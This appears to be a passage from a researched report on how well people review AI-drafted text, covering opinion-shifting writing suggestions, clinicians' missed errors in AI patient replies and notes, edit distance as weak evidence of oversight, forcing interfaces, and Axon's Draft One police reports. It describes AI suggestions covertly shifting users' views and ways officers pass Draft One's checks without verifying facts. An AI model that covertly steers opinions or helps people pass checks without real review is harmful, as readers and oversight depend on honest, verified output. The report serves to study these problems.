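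Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Seeing a suggestion about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final text, even after they accounted for text people had accepted directly. Some of this link may arise because the assistant continues what a person has written and may suggest a topic they were already about to raise. Still, the result suggests that a record of accepted words would miss some of the suggestions' influence.

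A larger follow-up to the 2023 experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had similar results. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, people answering survey questions on issues such as the death penalty moved towards the opinion in biased suggestions, including people who used none of the suggested text. They tended not to notice the bias or the change in their views. The article doesn't give the size of the shift.

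### Whether warnings help

In the follow-up, warning people that the AI was biased, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect, according to Scientific American.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that try to persuade people in conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 48% in two experiments with 3,208 people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People who saw these notices moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't.

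The difference may arise because a chatbot's arguments stay in its own messages, where a wary reader can discount them. Someone using a writing assistant may take up a suggested idea and finish the sentence in their own words, which leaves no separate message to distrust. But the experiments also differed in their topics, models and warnings. A fair test would give everyone the same arguments and the same warning, but present the arguments to half of them in a chat and to the other half as suggestions while they write.

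### Help and displacement

Human editors and older writing tools also shape what writers intend to say. A couple might read other people's wedding vows before writing their own, and a good editor may persuade an author to drop a chapter. People also change their minds while writing alone and, like the practitioners who revised their criteria, often learn what they want by seeing an attempt. These changes can't all make a text less the author's own, or hardly any published book would express its author.

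This reply is right that a changed intention isn't necessarily a loss, but it doesn't show that every change is a gain. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the speaker would have kept an equally polished line that said the opposite, for instance that Taylor was famously impatient and got things done because of it. If so, the speaker approved the line more because of how it was written than because of what Taylor was like. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment ran a similar test on groups of people and found that some opinions did follow the suggestions.

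Another test is whether the speaker can add anything from their own experience. If the line reminds them of the week Taylor spent training a nervous new colleague, the draft has helped them recall something they already knew. If they can only repeat the line, it probably came from the draft. But people are good at finding reasons for things they have already accepted, so it would also help to ask again a week later, without the draft.

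An AI model influences more people in the same way than a human editor does. The three models that Röttger and colleagues tested mostly shifted readers' impressions in the same direction. The shift was largest for people whose own writing seemed least confident, at 18.3 points for a writer near the bottom of the confidence range and 2.6 for one near the top. Hesitant writers may be pleased with the result, but readers lose one way to tell who is unsure.

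How much it matters whether a draft expresses its author depends on why someone is reading it. The landlord needs to know that the boiler is broken and when the tenant expects it to be repaired, so it matters little who thought of the phrasing. Taylor, however, will take the line about patience as a sign of what a friend thinks.

Software could keep a record of what the writer thought before seeing the AI's draft. *Borrowed or kept?* describes an experimental writing platform that hides the AI until the user has written a position and an outline of three to five points. For the toast, the speaker might write only that it should be warm, fairly funny and mention golf. The speaker couldn't tell from that outline whether the line about patience expresses what they feel. But before deciding whether to say it to Taylor, they could see that the idea came from the draft.

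## Clinicians reviewing AI-drafted messages, notes and reports

More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. If a clinician signs a draft that contains a mistake, the mistake can delay a patient's treatment, and the patient may not know that an AI system wrote the first version.

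### From draft to signature

Many American patients write to their clinics through a portal, a secure website connected to their medical record. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, reviewed 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to these messages. The usual workflow has four steps:

1. A patient sends a message, for example about a new symptom.
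2. A language model generates a reply, sometimes using information from the patient's record.
3. The clinician sees the draft below the message and chooses whether to start from it or from a blank reply.
4. The clinician edits the text and sends it.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses speech recognition to transcribe a recorded conversation and a language model to draft a medical note from the transcript. The clinician then reviews the note and approves it for the patient's record.

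Clinicians are responsible for any AI-drafted note or message they approve, but they check the two against different things. They can compare a note with what they remember of the appointment. To check a reply to a patient, they have to work out the right answer from the patient's message and record, and they may read the draft's answer before they have thought of their own.

### Four planted errors

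Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians review drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. As PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. They edited the drafts and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which MedStar Health's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* lists. Each called for a different kind of checking:

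| Error in the draft | What a physician needed to find it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt medicine name | A close reading of the draft |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current advice |
| The wrong level of urgency for a possible blood clot | The warning signs in the patient's message |
| No mention of possible diabetic ketoacidosis in a child | The warning signs in the message, and a diagnosis absent from the draft |

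The 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and each error was missed by at least 13 of them. Only one corrected all four errors. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

Those figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without finding its error. For each faulty draft, at most nine physicians sent it unedited but at least 13 left the error in, so at least four edited the draft but still sent the error.

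Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, and it needs urgent treatment. Like a stomach virus, it can cause vomiting and stomach pain, but it can also cause great thirst and frequent urination. The physicians could see a message describing a child with typical signs of the condition, and a draft reply giving general advice about stomach viruses. Neither Medical Economics nor PcMed Project mentions a medical record on the screen. A list of the patient's medicines might have helped the physicians with the misspelt name, but the message itself contained the evidence for ketoacidosis.

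The draft was dangerous because it didn't tell the parent to get urgent care, though its advice could have been sensible for a child with a virus. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged this omission. To find it, they had to diagnose the child from the message without relying on the draft. A physician who read the draft first could have taken the vomiting described in the message as a sign that the draft was right. Biro and colleagues suggest functional fixedness as one explanation, which here means failing to consider other diagnoses once a plausible one is available. They also suggest that seeing so many sound drafts made the physicians less watchful.

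Although 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one message containing an error, 95% agreed afterwards that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate.

Every physician in the simulation worked from a draft, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. They may have been less careful than usual because no real child was at risk, but at work they would have been interrupted more often and had other patients waiting.

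Some AI drafts are dangerous even when researchers haven't inserted errors. In an earlier simulation that Hu and colleagues review, oncologists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, the researcher Bitterman calls human review essential but says it "isn't a single solution", because clinicians who rely more on language models could miss harmful errors.

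### Drafted messages in working clinics

Clinicians usually don't use AI drafts when they have a choice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. According to audit logs, which record what each user does in the hospital's software, these professionals used 19.4% of the drafts overall. Changes to the prompt raised the rate from 12% to 20%.

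The software also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to look at. Turnaround was 6.76% shorter when staff used a draft, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, although using one took slightly more steps. The study was observational, so part of the saving may be due to staff using drafts mainly for messages that were quick to answer anyway.

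Hu and colleagues' review includes four earlier studies in working clinics, led by Afshar, English, Garcia and Tai-Seale. All four used drafts from GPT-4.

| Study | Clinicians | Drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afshar | 27, later 44 | 17.5%, later 35.8% | – |
| English | 119 | 12% | – |
| Garcia | 162 | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| Tai-Seale | 122, including 70 without drafts | – | Longer reading time, no change in replying time |

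The longer reading time in Tai-Seale's study could be a good sign if physicians spent it checking drafts against patients' messages, but they may have just had more text to read. In Garcia's study, clinicians saved no measurable time but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Editing a draft may feel easier than writing from scratch, even when it takes as long.

Afshar and colleagues measured the edit distance between drafts and the messages clinicians sent. Clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing, which seems to contradict the simulation, where more than a third of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Some of the difference may come from the denominator. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, including those clinicians ignored, it amounts to about one in seven of the drafts they used. Clinicians in practice can also discard a poor draft, while those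 in the simulation were there to review every one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that drafts in live pilots almost always needed editing.

These studies measured how often clinicians used drafts, how long they took and what they thought of the drafts, but not how many errors reached patients.

### The Dartmouth estimate

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) draws on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at an American hospital. The researchers estimated how much editing a draft would need by comparing it with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the draft, so no clinician edited a draft in the study. The researchers trained models on 144,000 of the conversations and ran their tests on 700 messages.

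For each sentence in the clinician's reply, a language model looked for matching content in the draft. Content with no match counted as something the clinician would have to add, and any draft content left over counted as something to delete. The researchers then calculated:

precision = matching content / all content in the draft

recall = matching content / all content in the clinician's reply

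edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has ten, and two sentences match. Recall is then 50%, precision is 20%, and the edit-F1 score is about 29%. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the share of editing the draft would save if additions and deletions count equally.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26% when the prompt explained what clinicians' replies typically contain. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 25%. Gemini was tested on 100 partly artificial messages because the researchers did not give commercial models real patients' messages. On 300 real messages, for which clinicians wrote ideal replies without the usual time pressure, small models averaged at most 14% with any adaptation method.

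These scores look less poor beside a comparison between clinicians. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, it scored only 24%. Competent people answer the same message differently, so a low score doesn't show that a draft is wrong. Even a draft that scores close to a colleague's reply may be unsafe, because the calculation treats a missing pleasantry and a missing warning alike.

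A 26% saving in edits also isn't a 26% saving in time, because clinicians can delete a paragraph in a second but have to read it first. They might also accept a reply that differs from the one they would have written. In *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's announcement of the study, the researchers say editing may take physicians longer than writing, but they leave measuring the time to future work. Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content.

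The study is more informative about what the drafts contain. Another model classified the sentences in clinicians' replies and in drafts from small models that had received little guidance:

| Content | Clinicians' replies that included it | Drafts that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

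Clinicians often asked for more information, but the models went straight to an answer. In an example from Dartmouth's announcement, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux felt constantly nauseous. The draft said that the medication might require some adjustment to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Someone who only corrected the draft's wording would not have asked that question. The researchers' own training method reduced the problem, raising the share of drafts that asked about symptoms to 29%.

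### What clinicians change in notes

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts of 200 notes with the versions that clinicians put in the record. The drafts came from two commercial products used by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. A program compared each pair word by word and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. Eight researchers then labelled the 713 edited passages by content, using more than one label where necessary.

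| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

Most edits changed the clinical content. One clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. Other edits changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit or corrected which side of the body a problem affected. Some edits categorized as style also changed the meaning, such as replacing "due to" with "likely due to", which turns a stated cause into a probable one.

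All 200 notes had at least one edit, because the researchers left out notes that clinicians had accepted unchanged. The results therefore describe how clinicians edit, but not how often they sign a draft unchanged. The researchers also had no recordings of the visits and didn't check whether the final notes were correct. When a clinician edited a note to say that a hospital stay was an emergency visit, they were probably fixing a mistake, but comparing the draft with the final note can't prove it.

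For the reasons behind such changes, the same team interviewed 30 clinicians who used one of these tools, from the company Abridge. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, group the answers under four aims:

| Aim | Clinicians who mentioned it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Making the note professional and quick to read | 26 |
| Adding the detail their specialty requires | 25 |
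| Meeting billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
| Correcting inaccuracies | 17 |

Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One draft attributed a transplant to the patient that the patient's spouse had received. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders for a different patient, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about them. Several clinicians said the software turned their guesses into firm diagnoses. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive".

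Clinicians also restored details the software had left out, especially symptoms they had asked about but the patient didn't have. A headache specialist might need the note to show that the patient had no loss of vision. If the draft omits this, someone who wasn't at the appointment can't tell that anyone asked.

Other edits had little to do with whether the draft was right. Clinicians listed the options they had discussed so that they could bill for the time, and recorded weeks of physiotherapy so that an insurer would approve an operation. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. These changes may be necessary, but a clinician could make many of them and still leave the wrong dose in the note.

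### Does review remove the errors?

AI-drafted notes can contain serious errors for reviewers to catch. In a study by O'Kane and colleagues, 1.47% of the sentences in AI-generated notes contained invented material, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information missing from the note. Evaluators classed 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as capable of causing major harm.

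The invention rate is per sentence of the note, while the omission rate is per sentence of the transcript. For a visit with a 200-sentence transcript and a 40-sentence note, these rates would give an average of 0.6 inventions, 0.3 of them major, and 6.9 omissions, 1.2 of them major. Although an invention is more likely to be major than an omission is, the reviewer would still have about four times as many major omissions as major inventions to find.

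In one study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught only about a third of the errors in draft replies to patients, but their task was harder because they had to judge whether fluent advice was right without an original to compare it with. A person checking a transcription can compare it with what someone actually said, and speech recognition errors often look odd. The studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but review probably works better when the reviewer has an independent record or memory of what the text should say.

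Radiologists can check an AI-drafted report against the scan. The most direct test of their review would be to count the errors left in reports after they edit AI drafts. Two sources give indirect evidence, one about errors before editing and the other about changes radiologists make with an AI's help.

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a chest X-ray study in which readers found 70.5% of AI-generated reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The rate of missed findings was 18.5% for the AI and 17.8% for the radiologists, and the rate of false findings was 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. Nobody had edited the AI reports, so their error rates show how much a reviewer would have to catch. A radiologist who checked only the statements in the draft would overlook the missed findings,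 which were more common than the false ones.

In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists diagnosed cases with and without help from DeepSeek-R1, a language model. The researchers classified 500 cases by what happened to the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correct both times | 362 |
| Wrong both times | 10 |
| Changed with the AI's help, now correct | 104 |
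| Changed with the AI's help, now wrong | 24 |

The model's help improved the results overall, but the radiologists had changed 24 of the 34 diagnoses that were wrong at the end with its help. These changes could mean that the radiologists had accepted the model's mistakes, even though an edit usually looks like independent judgement. The study covers only diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many errors in the rest of a report would remain after editing.

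### Edit distance as evidence of oversight

Hospitals could monitor clinicians' review by automatically calculating the edit distance for every draft. Extensive changes would show that clinicians had at least looked at the text, but few changes could mean either that the drafts were good or that nobody was reading them.

A simple model shows why the number of edits can't settle the matter. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error and *r* the share of those errors that clinicians find and correct. If clinicians change nothing else and no draft has more than one error, then:

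share of drafts edited = *q* × *r*

share sent with an error = *q* × (1 − *r*)

Here are three imaginary clinics:

| Clinic | Drafts with an error | Errors corrected | Drafts edited | Replies sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| C | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Clinics A and B have the same editing rate, but B's patients receive 21 times as many faulty replies. Nobody at C reads the drafts, yet its patients are much better off than B's because its model makes few mistakes. But if an update made C's model worse, every new error would reach a patient, and the editing rate would still be zero.

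Real editing is harder to interpret because clinicians also make changes unrelated to errors. Deleting "I'm sorry to hear you're feeling unwell." gives an edit distance of 40 characters, while adding "likely" before "due to" gives seven, including the space. A hospital that added up characters would give the first edit more weight, even though the second may prevent a false diagnosis from entering someone's record.

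The amount of editing also depends on who is doing it. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated replies written by GPT-4 and by healthcare professionals. Their agreement on whether a reply was usable as a draft was 0.012, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. One physician might therefore rewrite a draft that another would send unchanged, even if both read it carefully.

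Clinicians can also reduce the number of edits by giving the software more information during the appointment. Some of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed had begun to do this. When a patient points to a rash, for example, one clinician says aloud that it is on the right arm. Others summarise the plan at the end of the visit. Their notes should need fewer corrections, so an edit count would not distinguish these attentive clinicians from colleagues who had stopped reading the drafts.

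Studies of editing also record different things, and not all of them observed any editing:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Real editing? | Errors left in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Drafts and edited replies in a simulation | Yes | Counted |
| Afshar and colleagues | Drafts and messages that clinicians sent | Yes | Not counted |
| *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* | Logs of draft use, time and steps | Real use, but not a measure of edits | Not counted |
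| Seegmiller and colleagues | Drafts and replies written independently | No, inferred from similarity | Not counted |
| Guo and colleagues | Drafts and final notes | Yes | Not counted |

Only the simulation combined real editing with a list of known errors, so the other four studies can't show what share of errors the reviewers caught.

### Telling a good draft from an unread one

A hospital could measure the same thing in its own clinics by auditing a random sample of drafts, including those that clinicians sent unchanged. The audit would have four steps:

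1. An independent clinician reads the patient's message and record, without the draft, and lists what a safe reply must contain.
2. The same clinician then reads the draft and marks any error or omission that could affect the patient's care.
3. A second clinician repeats both steps, and the two resolve their disagreements.
4. The hospital compares the marked errors with the changes that the signing clinician made.

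The audit would show whether the edit distance is low because the unedited drafts are sound or because clinicians missed errors that any careful reader should have caught. It would also find drafts that clinicians edited without correcting the error. The auditors have to judge specific risks to the patient, because physicians agree so little on the broader question of whether a draft is usable. For notes, they would also need the recording of the visit, since neither the draft nor the final text shows everything the patient said.

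Such an audit would be expensive because it would need a large sample. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a sample of 500 would include only about 50 errors, and the estimated share that clinicians correct would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Planting known errors in test drafts would provide more cases at lower cost.

Audit logs can help identify drafts that nobody read. A clinician who approves a 200-word reply after three seconds can't have read it all. But a longer time doesn't prove careful review, because the clinician might have been on the telephone, or might have read every word of a reply about stomach viruses without considering ketoacidosis.

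Researchers would need to extend the simulation to learn whether the drafts make physicians miss things. They could randomly assign physicians to answer the same patient messages with sound drafts, faulty drafts or no drafts. If physicians edited the faulty drafts no more than the sound ones, their editing would have little to do with errors. If physicians without drafts recognised the child's ketoacidosis more often than those given a faulty draft, the draft would be part of the reason the others missed it.

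## Interfaces that force or record review

A hospital that audits old messages learns which errors its clinicians missed, but only after patients have received the messages. The software people use to review drafts can influence the review itself. It can make checking easier, for example by linking each statement to its source, but leave users to decide whether to check. It can require part of the review by blocking a draft from being sent until the user answers a question or fills in a blank. It can also keep a record of the review for someone else to inspect.

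These measures affect the decision to check in different ways. A source link makes checking easier. A compulsory step forces users to act, although they can still do it carelessly. A record may make a missed error more serious for the person who signs, provided they expect someone to look at it. That matters in police work, where an officer signs the report and somebody else may face charges because of it.

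### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function requires users to make a judgement or take an action before the interface shows or accepts the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist might make a doctor rule out another diagnosis before settling on one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary and forcing versions of an AI interface in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing versions, people had to click to see it, make their own choice first,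 or wait 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing review recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost through wrong suggestions, but they would still have done better on those questions with no AI. It made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions, which implies that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72% without it). Forcing review is therefore most useful where accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one.

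People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences weren't significant. Buçinca and colleagues didn't list time among their measures, but the compulsory wait alone would add six and a half minutes to a block of 13 questions.

### Forcing people to question a plan

Earlier studies of overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions (*Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 2026), and picking an ingredient from a list is very different from reviewing a page of prose. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer material in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a plausible planted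 error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

Before giving their final verdict, one group of participants had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who imagined a failed step accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's claim that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance is therefore based on a comparison with another forcing question, not with ordinary review.

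The raw figures show that the assumptions group was more accurate than the control group, and that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite in both cases. This could have happened if the analysis counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case its results would favour the assumptions question. The paper doesn't resolve the contradiction.

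The forcing questions didn't significantly increase the workload people reported. Participants found the question about a failed step more helpful, even though it was associated with the most overreliance. A company that chose between the two questions by asking its users could easily pick the worse one.

### Blanks and required changes in police reports

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects a recording, enters the type of incident and the severity of any charge, and can dictate or type further details. A language model then writes a narrative from these details and a transcript of the audio. By default, officers can't use Draft One for felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, but police departments can change this.

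The program can't include what nobody said aloud, so a draft may leave out the smell of alcohol in a car unless the officer mentioned it. Where expected information is missing from the audio, the draft contains a blank in brackets. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft about a traffic stop, with a blank for the officer to insert the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". The software won't accept a report that still contains a blank.

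Blanks make some omissions visible, which marked changes and source links can't do. But they appear only where the model predicts a gap, and they may encourage an officer to supply a reason that hadn't occurred to them at the time.

Departments can add other checks, and an officer can pass any of them without verifying the facts:

| Check | What the officer must do | How to pass without verifying the facts |
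|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Leave no bracketed blank in the report | Delete the blanks |
| Obvious errors (optional) | Remove absurd sentences that the software has inserted | Skim for absurd sentences |
| Minimum change (optional) | Change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Move a paragraph |
| Acknowledgement | Type their name under a statement that the report is accurate | Type their name |

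Axon says in its publicity for Draft One that officers "must manually fill in these blanks". But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that investigated the product in 2025, found that officers could quickly delete them. The guide's rules for counting changes take this into account, since replacing a blank with new text counts towards the minimum but deleting it doesn't.

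The minimum-change rule uses edit distance as proof of review. If a 400-word draft is accurate, a 10% threshold makes the officer change 40 words that were already right. Departments can instead make the threshold a recommendation, so the software shows a warning but accepts the report.

According to EFF, Axon told a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

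### What a planted error tests

A police department can set Axon's software to add obvious errors to an AI-generated draft after the officer has previewed it and inserted it into the report. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". The officer can't submit the report until they have removed all such sentences.

Removing the squirrels shows that the officer looked at that part of the text, but not that they would catch a plausible falsehood. EFF asks what happens when someone says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. If the draft says the person agreed with the officer, or even confessed, the sentence will look like any other. To find the mistake, the officer has to remember the conversation or replay it.

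Suppose an officer reads every word but recognises only 30% of plausible errors, roughly the rate among the physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients. The officer would have a perfect record of removing planted errors, such as the squirrels, but would leave 70% of the plausible ones in the reports. The City of Boulder acknowledges that drafts can contain mistakes, but it goes too far when it says that safeguards and an officer's approval ensure accuracy.

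Obvious errors might still help, because an officer who has to read the draft might notice other problems. They might also teach officers to look for nonsense and stop once they find it. A trial could test this by giving every officer the same drafts with a few plausible errors, adding obvious ones for half the officers, and counting how many plausible errors each group found.

Departments could also plant plausible errors themselves, which would better test whether people check the reports. In real reports, a missed error could end up as evidence, so the software would have to remove any that remained before the report was filed. Training exercises would not carry this risk.

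### Whether officers save time

Compulsory checks are easier to justify if the draft saves more time than the checks take. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon advertised Draft One with a police department's claim that it had cut report-writing time by 82%, a figure based on officers' own estimates.

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, either to use Draft One or to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, Draft One had no significant effect on the time between opening a report and submitting it. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect.

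Reports in Manchester had previously taken an average of about 55 minutes, so an 82% reduction would have saved about 45 minutes. The researchers planned the trial to detect a saving of 10 minutes, so it could have missed a smaller one. The trial took place in 2024, and a newer version might perform differently.

The trial compared Draft One as a whole with ordinary writing, so it can't show how much time the checks took. It also didn't measure accuracy. To measure the effect of the checks, a department would have to switch them on for some officers and off for others, then compare the time spent and the errors left in the reports.

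### What happens to the first draft

Readers can't reliably tell from the text whether an officer used Draft One, so anyone who wants to know what the AI wrote needs a record. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, describes a study in which reviewers read 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with the program, and did no better than chance at identifying those 20.

When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, Draft One kept no record of the first draft. An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said it had copied the existing process for police reports, in which only the final, approved version is saved.

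EFF objected that an officer revising text from a company's software is different from an officer revising their own words. If a report contains a falsehood, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can check that claim unless the AI-generated draft was saved.

Axon's *FAQ* (2025), from the month before EFF's investigation, describes comparing drafts with submitted reports, after removing personal information, to make the product more accurate.

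Axon has since changed the product. The 2026 guide describes a setting, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. It is off by default, and it doesn't save the versions in between. Departments can also now export a list of all Draft One use, which EFF had found they couldn't do.

### California's law

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Under the state's usual rule for new laws, it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. An analysis for the California Legislature sets out what such a report must contain:

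- The name of every AI program used, and the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- The officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

According to the analysis, the disclosure may appear either on each page or in the body of the text, but some summaries, including LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), mention only disclosure on each page.

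The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, so a California department that left Axon's draft-keeping setting off would need another way to save the drafts. The agency also needs an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any recordings used to create the report. According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement.

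The disclosure also makes the reports easier to find. EFF asked several police agencies for reports written with Draft One. An Indiana agency that didn't require a disclosure said it couldn't search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required the disclosure, searched for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports.

### What a kept draft can show

Suppose a driver says "yeah" while listening, the AI writes that he admitted speeding, and the officer signs the report. A defence lawyer who later finds the same sentence in the saved draft knows that the software wrote it and the officer left it in. She still needs the recording to show that the sentence is false, and she can't tell whether the officer checked it or never read it. This comparison is less detailed than InkSync's audit view, which also highlights new information.

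The saved draft did not stop the officer from signing. Officers might check more carefully if they expected a lawyer to compare the versions, but this would depend on how often anyone did. Saved drafts could be more useful in bulk, because a department could audit a sample against the recordings, as a hospital could with its messages.

Even a complete set of drafts may not show which words came from the officer and which from the AI. According to its user guide, Draft One doesn't store the details officers dictate or type before generating a draft, only the fact that they provided some. If an officer types that the driver smelled of alcohol, the model works this into the narrative, and in the saved draft it looks like the AI's contribution. The law defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by AI", according to another analysis for the California Legislature. That definition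 doesn't clearly cover a text built partly from the officer's notes.

The same step, which officers can currently skip, could become a cognitive forcing function. If officers had to state the main facts from memory before seeing a draft, they could compare the draft with their own account. Some of Buçinca and colleagues' participants similarly had to choose an ingredient first. If the software also kept the officer's statement, a lawyer could see what the officer remembered, what the AI wrote and what the officer signed. This would take officers longer, and the Manchester trial found no significant time saving to offset it.

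## Steering and checking work done in many steps

An officer using Draft One can read the whole report before anyone acts on it. People who use an AI agent often see much less. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, editing files or placing orders, and it may take dozens of actions before the user sees a result. The user could step in at any action, but few people watch every one. An early mistake can carry over into later steps, as in the chained edits of DELEGATE-52.

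Suppose a developer at a housing charity asks an agent to let tenants attach photographs to the repair reports on its website. She can steer the work in four ways:

| Means of steering | When she uses it | What she looks at | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Before the work starts | A few steps in plain words | A step that should be there and isn't |
| Approving actions | Before each action | One command or one change to a file | Whether the actions add up to what she asked for |
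| Interrupting | During the work | A running record of actions | Anything that happens while she is looking elsewhere |
| Undoing | Afterwards | The result | Mistakes that aren't visible in the result |

### Editing the plan

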